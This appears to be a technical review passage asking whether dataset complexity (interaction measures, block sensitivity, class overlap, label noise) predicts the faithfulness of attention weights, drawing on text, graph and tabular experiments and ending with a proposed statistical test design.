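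Information theory can detect any kind of statistical dependence. It measures the uncertainty of a variable by its entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constant has an entropy of 0. The total correlation of several inputs is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$TC = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

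Two fair bits that are always equal have a total correlation of $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which two such bits accompany an output that never changes, so neither bit carries any information about the output. Inputs can therefore be highly correlated without offering redundant evidence for a label.

Inputs can also carry redundant evidence without being correlated. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) distinguishes redundancy already present in the inputs from redundancy that the rule creates. The AND rule creates redundancy even when its two bits are independent, because a 0 in either bit is enough to show that the label is 0.

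### The information carried by two random bits

Mutual information measures how much an input reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Two independent fair bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are enough to show how this quantity depends on the labelling rule.

If the label equals $X_1$, the label's entropy is 1 bit. Knowing $X_1$ removes all of that uncertainty, so $X_1$ carries 1 bit of information about the label and $X_2$ carries none.

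Under AND, the label is 1 in one case out of four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If $X_1$ is 0, the label must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If $X_1$ is 1, the label equals $X_2$ and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so $X_1$ alone provides $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits of information about the label, and so does $X_2$.

Under XOR, the label is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing only $X_1$ gives no information about the label, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on $X_2$. The same is true of knowing only $X_2$, but the two bits together determine the label.

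A common measure of feature interaction subtracts what the inputs carry separately from what they carry together:

$$II = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - I(X_1; Y) - I(X_2; Y).$$

The table gives the results in bits, as Timme and colleagues report them.

| | Copy of $X_1$ | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in $X_1$ alone | 1 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Information in $X_2$ alone | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Information in both together | 1 | 0.811 | 1 |
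| Interaction | 0 | 0.189 | 1 |

Researchers agree on the first three rows, but not on how much of the 0.811 bits under AND comes from combining the inputs. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives 0.189 bits, on the grounds that independent inputs cannot be redundant. Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition, which Timme and colleagues also apply, counts the 0.311 bits in each input as the same information and therefore leaves 0.5 bits for the combination. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives 0.311 bits, the most a signal can reveal about the label without revealing anything about either input alone. The best such signal indicates only whether the two bits differ, and when they do, the label must be 0.

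Redundancy can also hide an interaction, because it lowers $II$. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and the label are all copies of the same bit, $II$ is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. A dataset that contains both this kind of redundancy and an XOR rule can therefore have an $II$ of zero.

These measures describe the labelling rule well, but calculating them requires the probability of every combination of inputs and labels. Twenty inputs with two possible values each have more than a million combinations. Researchers cannot estimate all these probabilities for ordinary text, so they need an approximation.

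### How many separate changes would flip the label

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, proposed a measure that works for text. It is based on the sensitivity of a rule $f$ at an input $x$, which is the number of bits that would change the label if flipped one at a time:

$$s(f, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big],$$

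where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input with bit $i$ flipped. XOR has a sensitivity of 2 for every pair of bits, because flipping either one changes the label. Under AND, the sensitivity is 2 for (1, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0), an average of 1. Copying one bit also gives an average of 1, so average sensitivity can't distinguish these two rules even though they spread information differently.

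Two changes adapt the idea to language. The measure considers groups of words as well as single words, since replacing a whole phrase can reverse an opinion when replacing one adjective would not. It also considers how likely each replacement is. The result, called block sensitivity, is

$$bs(f, x) = \max_{P_1, \dots, P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P_i\big).$$

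Each word of the text belongs to exactly one of the groups $P_1, \dots, P_k$. The variance is large when plausible replacements for a group often change the label. To estimate the variance, Hahn and colleagues used the language model XLNet to generate replacements and RoBERTa, trained on the task, to label the resulting texts.

Their examples from SST-2 show what block sensitivity measures. The sentence "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a block sensitivity of 0.93. Its adjectives are all positive, and the model found only one group of words whose replacement could flip the label. The sentence "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has a block sensitivity of 1.88, because replacements in any of three separate places could make it negative. Low sensitivity is thus often a sign that several words give evidence for the same label.

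Across 15 tasks, sensitivity was low for sentiment and other simple text classification, and for recognising duplicate Quora questions. It was highest for three tasks designed to require reasoning: deciding whether one text implies another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and what a pronoun refers to. The more sensitive the task, the less a bidirectional LSTM without pretraining improved on always choosing the most common class (correlation −0.82). For RoBERTa, there was no such relationship (−0.05).

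Estimating sensitivity requires a model that is already good at the task. When Hahn and colleagues used the LSTM to label texts for the implication task, at which it was no better than chance, every text seemed to have the same low sensitivity of about 0.5. Human labels gave a better check, producing values that correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for the implication task. The researchers also had to limit which groups of words they considered. For 20 short sentences, a complete search raised the average sensitivity from 1.35 to 1.59 but hardly changed which sentences were most sensitive.

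### The accuracy lost with uniform attention

The attention debate produced its own measure, which tests whether a network needs to select inputs at all. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained each LSTM classifier twice, once with learned attention and once with every weight fixed at $1/n$. The measure is the difference in performance:

$$\Delta = F1_{\text{learned}} - F1_{\text{uniform}}.$$

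| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the last two datasets were unsuitable for the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". As with Haab and colleagues' bags, a network that can classify by simple averaging gains little from learning the right weights, so other weights unsurprisingly produce the same predictions. Finding such weights is not evidence about attention in networks that have to select their inputs.

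Deciding which datasets are suitable takes judgement. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case, although its difference is almost the same as that of the hockey and baseball posts. The test set for those posts has only 334 texts, so a difference of 0.008 corresponds to about three texts. The attention weights for SST later proved stable across random seeds, which they took as support for keeping it. However, the network with uniform attention reproduced the original predictions on SST better than their adversarial training did for a similar change in attention, which counts against keeping the dataset.

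A network can depend on its learned attention weights even if training with uniform attention lowers performance only slightly. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of a trained LSTM on the hockey and baseball posts, its F1 score fell by 14.1 points, compared with the 0.8 points lost by training with uniform attention from the start. The uniform baseline is therefore a test of whether the task requires selection, and shuffling is needed to test whether a given network's predictions depend on the weights it has learned.

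Unlike Fisher's ratio or mutual information, the difference also depends on the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-level networks give these values for the same data:

| Dataset | Difference, LSTM | Difference, word-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.069 | 0.295 |
| Anaemia | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| IMDB | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| SST | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The contrast is largest for diabetes. Uniform attention gives each word of an average discharge summary a weight of about 0.0005, so the few words that indicate diabetes barely affect the word-level network's prediction. Its F1 score of 0.404 is a little better than the 0.33 it would get by predicting diabetes for every patient. The LSTM can avoid this problem by carrying information from those words into other hidden states. The same texts and labels therefore seem to require far more selection for the word-level network than for the LSTM.

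## Whether dataset complexity predicts when attention can be trusted

No known study has calculated a complexity measure for a range of datasets and tested whether it predicts how faithful attention weights are. Indirect evidence suggests that some properties of a dataset matter, such as whether a few inputs decide the label and how much the classes overlap. It doesn't show that attention generally becomes less trustworthy as datasets get harder. In one experiment, attention picked out the relevant inputs even when a third of the labels were wrong.

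Two experiments with artificial data come close to directly testing whether complexity predicts attention's reliability, because the researchers controlled which inputs mattered. Amini and Kosseim's faithfulness score fell as the number of informative words rose, but many of their scores came from adversarial networks that had failed to copy the original predictions. Haab and colleagues found attention less reliable when the label involved two populations instead of one. However, attention did worse on AND than on XOR, even though XOR involves the stronger interaction.

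### A rough check on six text datasets

Published results for six text datasets allow a rough check of one measure, the F1 score that a network loses if it trains with uniform attention. The table lists this loss from Wiegreffe and Pinter, the F1 lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled a trained network's attention weights, and the average Kendall coefficient between attention and gradients from Jain and Wallace. All three pairs used similar LSTM classifiers.

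| Dataset | Average length in words | F1 points lost, uniform attention | F1 points lost, shuffled weights | Agreement with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 6.9 | All | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 3.9 | 22.4 | 0.47 |
| IMDB | 179 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 0.44 |
| SST | 19 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.35 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.8 | 14.1 | 0.14 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.39 |

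Tutek and Šnajder left diabetes out of their main results because every change to the attention weights reduced F1 to 0.

Ranking the six datasets by the loss with uniform attention gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the loss from shuffling, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.73. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely about 3 per cent of the time. The coefficient between the uniform-attention ranking and the ranking by gradient agreement is 0.47, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that closely about 14 per cent of the time.

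Text length is about as good a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.60 in both cases. The hospital discharge summaries are by far the longest texts and also have the largest F1 losses. Six datasets are too few to tell whether these losses come from the need to select inputs, the length of the texts or something else about medical records. The two kinds of F1 loss are also closely related, since both measure how much the network's performance depends on its attention weights, and neither measures whether the largest weights are on the right words.

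### Single texts, pairs of texts and translation

The differences between types of task are larger. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify single texts, to classify or answer questions about pairs of texts, and to translate between English and German. They compared learned attention with uniform attention, imposed either from the start of training or only afterwards, and also shuffled the learned weights.

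The table shows their results for networks with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which has its own quality score.

| Task | Score with learned attention | Change, uniform from the start | Change, uniform after training | Change, shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
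| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one statement | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two statements | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three statements | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |
| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
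| Translation, news commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Training with uniform attention hardly affected scores on single-text tasks, but it lowered scores on text-pair and translation tasks by about half on average. The paper gives the average relative loss for single-text tasks as 0.1 per cent, although its table implies about 0.6 per cent. Shuffling the attention weights also changed individual predictions much less for single texts than for pairs or translations, even when one word had at least three quarters of the attention.

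Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention is interpretable when the weights depend on two parts of the input, or on the input and the text generated so far, but not when they depend on a single text. But the large losses may have come from the design of their networks. In the networks for pairs of texts, the classifier receives a weighted average of one text's hidden states. The other text can affect the prediction only by changing the weights, so making them uniform removes its influence entirely. For SNLI, accuracy fell to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. A network that also passed the second text directly to its classifier might lose much less.

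Translation has a milder version of this problem. With uniform attention, the network receives the same average of the source sentence for every word it produces, so it can't focus on different source words for different output words. It still receives some information about the whole sentence, which may be why it kept two thirds of its score on Multi30k, a collection of short image descriptions. It kept less than a third on news commentary.

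These results show that some networks need their attention weights, but not that the weights are faithful. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention and gradients agreed less for SNLI and the CNN questions than for IMDB, although attention is much more necessary for the first two.

The bAbI results also give no sign that attention matters more when a network has to combine more inputs. Making attention uniform after training lowers performance by 60 to 64 points on all three sets of questions.

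### How far apart the classes in a graph must be

*Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) provides more precise evidence about class overlap, through theorems about networks that classify the nodes of a graph. These networks average each node's features with those of its neighbours, and attention determines how much each neighbour counts. If most links join nodes of the same class, attention should favour links within a class and ignore those between classes.

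The theorems concern random graphs with $n$ nodes in two classes. A node's features follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Two nodes of the same class have a link with probability $p$, and two nodes of different classes have one with probability $q$. The important quantity is

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sigma},$$

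which is half the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations.

If $\kappa$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, some attention mechanism can separate all links within classes from all links between them, with probability approaching 1 as the graph grows. When $p$ is at least $q$, each link within a class gets a weight of about $2/(np)$. A node has about $np/2$ neighbours of its own class, so these neighbours share nearly all the attention equally.

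This mechanism needs two layers, because recognising a useful link is an XOR problem. A link is useful exactly when the features of both nodes point towards the same class. The original graph attention network scores links with a single layer, so it can't make this distinction however far apart the classes are. Whether attention succeeds depends on the network as well as the data.

When $\kappa$ is small, no attention mechanism can separate the links reliably. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that even the best one misjudges at least a share $2\Phi_c(\kappa)^2$ of the links between classes, where $\Phi_c(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\kappa$. The actual share can be much larger. If $p = q$, the best rule checks whether both nodes seem to belong to the same class. It misjudges a link whenever exactly one of the two nodes seems to belong to the wrong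 class, which happens with probability $2\Phi_c(\kappa)(1 - \Phi_c(\kappa))$.

| $\kappa$ | Distance between means | Proved minimum of misjudged links | Misjudged by the best rule when $p = q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 standard deviation | 19% | 43% |
| 1 | 2 standard deviations | 5% | 27% |
| 2 | 4 standard deviations | 0.1% | 4% |

Another theorem covers the usual single-layer mechanism when $\kappa$ stays below a fixed limit. For almost every node, at least nine tenths of the neighbours in each class get weights within a constant factor of uniform attention. Fountoulakis and colleagues take this to mean that attention can't give important links more weight than unimportant ones. The theorem is slightly weaker than that claim, because a constant factor would still allow some links to have twice the weight of others.

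Correct attention doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. The researchers proved that even a mechanism with full information about which links are useful misclassifies many nodes if the class means are close enough together. A user could correctly tell from its weights which neighbours were relevant, but couldn't conclude that the prediction was reliable.

The theorems imply that attention is most certain to find the useful links when the task doesn't require them, which makes class separation less useful as a guide to when attention can be trusted. When the classes are far enough apart for attention to separate the links perfectly, a linear classifier can identify every node's class from its own features, without using the graph.

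Once $\kappa$ reaches $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, or about 3.7 for 1,000 nodes, the same mechanism can also classify every node correctly with different settings, which give a very large weight to each node's own features. Fountoulakis and colleagues noted that more than one kind of "good" attention can therefore produce accurate predictions. Jain and Wallace raised the same problem about text classifiers, but here it arises because the data are easy.

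Simulations with 1,000 nodes agreed with the theorems. As the researchers moved the classes apart, the weights of the two-layer mechanism changed from nearly uniform to concentrated on the useful links. However, they set the parameters by hand according to the theory instead of training the networks. The simulations therefore show that attention can concentrate on the useful links, but not that training will make it do so. In one of the mosaic experiments by Pandey and colleagues, a network that could have focused perfectly didn't learn to do so.

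Both the theorems and the simulations ask whether attention finds useful links, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

### Tables with overlapping classes

In *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data with varying class overlap. Their network, sTabNet, gives each column of a table an attention weight and passes the weighted columns to a layer in which each unit receives only some of them. They used artificial tables with 1,000 rows, six classes and 100 features, of which ten were informative and 90 random noise. A separation setting between 0.1 and 1 controlled how far apart the classes were. They repeated the experiment at each setting with 100 random splits into training and test data.

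One study compared sTabNet with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost's accuracy fell steadily as the classes moved closer together, until it was near chance. At that point, neither its importance scores nor its SHAP values clearly separated the informative features from the noise. sTabNet's accuracy fell less, and its attention weights separated the two more clearly. On harder tables, sTabNet needed longer training to improve both its accuracy and this separation.

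The researchers also added more noise features while keeping ten informative ones. The importance XGBoost gave its features fell, but attention weights still separated informative features from noise. In another test, they removed features one at a time in order of average attention weight and retrained the network after each removal. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the features with the highest weights first.

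This experiment comes closest to testing class overlap directly, but overlap lowered the models' accuracy as well as changing their importance scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether overlap affects explanations of equally accurate models. The SHAP values explained a different model, XGBoost, so their failure doesn't show that attention explains the same network better than SHAP does. Retraining after each removal also means that the network being tested isn't the one that produced the weights.

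### Noise, wrong labels and redundant features

A pretrained model may be much less sensitive to difficult data. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) studied TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on a very large number of synthetic tables. Given a new table of labelled examples and the cases to classify, it makes predictions without further training.

The researchers created two-class tables in which only two features determined the label, changing one property of the tables at a time. They then ranked the features by how much attention each received.

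| Property | Range tested | Rank of the two informative features by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Total features, the rest random | 4 to 512 | Always the top two |
| Features correlated with the informative ones | 1 to 128, out of 512 features | Sometimes not both in the top two |
| Labelled examples | 1,500 to 12,000 | Remained at the top |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 35 per cent | Remained at the top |

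The quality of the predictions stayed high throughout.

Attention still ranked the informative features first in the tables with wrong labels, which counts against the idea that complex data make attention untrustworthy. Bae and Jeong's complexity measure, which compares the labels of neighbouring examples, would be very high for these tables. If 35 per cent of labels are wrong, two neighbours that should have the same label have different ones with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. With two equally large classes, the measure would be at least 0.455/0.5 = 0.91, close to the value of 1 for completely random labels.

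Correlated features caused more trouble than random ones, because they carry some of the same information about the label. Ordinary complexity measures could easily miss these correlations. The principal component measure, for example, detects only linear correlations, and these were nonlinear.

Attention to a correlated feature may be accurate, because TabPFN can get the same information from that feature as from the original and may really have used it. SHAP supports this possibility, since one of the original two features also dropped out of SHAP's top two when the table had eight correlated features. In that case, attention would show a developer which feature the model used, but it would mislead a scientist who wanted to know which feature generated the label.

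Hu and Ghelichi suggested that TabPFN ignores noise so well because its synthetic training tables contained irrelevant features. They called this a hypothesis because they couldn't retrain the model on different data. If it is correct, the complexity of a new table matters less than whether the model was pretrained on similar tables. Their experiments used only synthetic tables. They also averaged attention over many rows, so the results show which features receive the most attention across a table, not whether attention explains individual predictions.

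*TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) extends TabPFN to tables with more than 30,000 features by further training on artificially widened tables. Medical researchers often have such data because they can measure thousands of molecules in each of a few patients. SHAP takes a great deal of computation on tables this wide, so Kolberg and colleagues instead scored each feature by its average attention to the label. Many of the highest-ranked features in real data matched earlier biological findings. Raieli and colleagues found many cancer-related genes among the 100 genes with the largest attention weights in a breast cancer dataset. These matches make the rankings plausible, but they don't show that the predictions depended on those features.

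### Evidence from other explanation methods

Some researchers have related dataset properties more directly to explanation quality, but they studied post-hoc methods, so their results only suggest what might be true of attention.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compares explanations of image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs from many more categories). Its measure of data complexity combines image size, the number of colour channels and the number of categories. It tests whether explanations follow a known trend, for example as a model gradually changes.

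Data complexity affected faithfulness more than the model's parameter count did, but the effect depended on the method. Integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image, did well throughout. The plain gradient was more faithful on the ImageNet photographs than on simpler images, a result the paper calls strange. If complexity can make one post-hoc method better and others worse, results for these methods can't replace a test of attention. The three datasets also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

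More datasets are available for tabular data, but the results are equally mixed. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* examines methods such as LIME and finds only a weak to moderate relationship between the number of features and the faithfulness of explanations.

The same paper argues that explanation quality depends more on how complicated a model's decision boundary is than on how well the model predicts, and that complex datasets produce complicated boundaries. This is plausible for LIME, because its linear model fits a sharply curved boundary badly. The argument doesn't carry over directly to attention weights, which don't approximate the boundary. The number of features is also a poor measure of how complicated the boundary is.

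In a 2021 benchmark, Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from different post-hoc methods. This comparison can show that the methods disagree more on some datasets than on others, but not which of them is wrong.

### How to test whether complexity predicts faithfulness

A direct test would need many datasets, because each dataset provides only one value of complexity, however many networks are trained on it. Researchers would need about 29 datasets to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between complexity and reliability at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Most experiments on attention have used fewer than 15 datasets.

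Researchers should choose the complexity measure before they see any results. Testing each of the 22 measures in Lorena and colleagues' collection against three faithfulness scores would give 66 correlations, and about three would be significant by chance. They should also calculate the measure without using the network they want to explain, which rules out the loss from uniform attention.

They also have to decide whether to measure whole inputs or their parts. Pandey and colleagues illustrate the difference with mosaics of two segments. The foreground and background segments are well separated, and so are the two foreground classes, but the mosaics form a much more complicated pattern because the foreground can be in either position. The dataset would therefore look difficult if measured by whole mosaics and easy if measured by segments.

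Comparing faithfulness across datasets is harder than it seems. Redundant evidence lowers comprehensiveness even for a perfect explanation, so the score would fall with redundancy whether or not the explanations got worse. One partial remedy is to compare attention with a random ranking and with the best ranking available for the same network:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{attention}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{best}} - F_{\text{random}}}.$$

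Here $F$ is the comprehensiveness of each ranking. In Liu and colleagues' general networks, attention scored 0.248, random rankings 0.060 and integrated gradients 0.370, so $S = 0.188/0.310 \approx 0.61$. The best possible ranking may be better than any that available methods produce, so the test should also include datasets built so that researchers know which inputs are relevant.

Several random seeds are necessary because networks with equal accuracy can have very different attention. For each dataset $d$ and trained network $r$, researchers could then fit a model such as

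$$S_{dr} = b_0 + b_1 C_d + b_2 A_{dr} + b_3 \log L_d + b_4 \log M_r + u_d + e_{dr},$$

where $C_d$ is the dataset's complexity, $A_{dr}$ the network's accuracy, $L_d$ the average input length and $M_r$ the number of parameters. The term $u_d$ allows each dataset to differ from the others for unknown reasons, and $e_{dr}$ is the variation between networks trained on the same data. The question is whether $b_1$ differs from zero.

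Researchers should report results both with and without controlling for accuracy. Complexity may reduce faithfulness by making the network less accurate, and controlling for accuracy would hide that effect. Without the control, that effect would be mixed with any effect that complexity has on equally accurate networks. Accuracy is no substitute for complexity, though. When Pandey and colleagues' softmax networks averaged raw segments, they were more accurate on mosaics of points than on mosaics of photographs, but they focused on the correct segment slightly less often.

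A relationship between dataset complexity and attention's reliability found in some datasets also has to hold in others. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, by Madsen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted misleading clues in real datasets and checked whether explanations revealed them. How faithful the explanations were depended on both the model and the task. Madsen and colleagues concluded that results from such partly artificial data don't carry over to the models and datasets that people want to use.

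The decisive test is therefore to fit the model on some datasets and predict $S$ for others. Complexity is useful only if adding it makes these predictions more accurate than using input length, accuracy and model size alone. Related datasets should be kept together, either all used for fitting or all used for testing. For example, the diabetes and anaemia tasks both use hospital discharge summaries, so a model fitted on one could predict $S$ well for the other without having learned anything about complexity.
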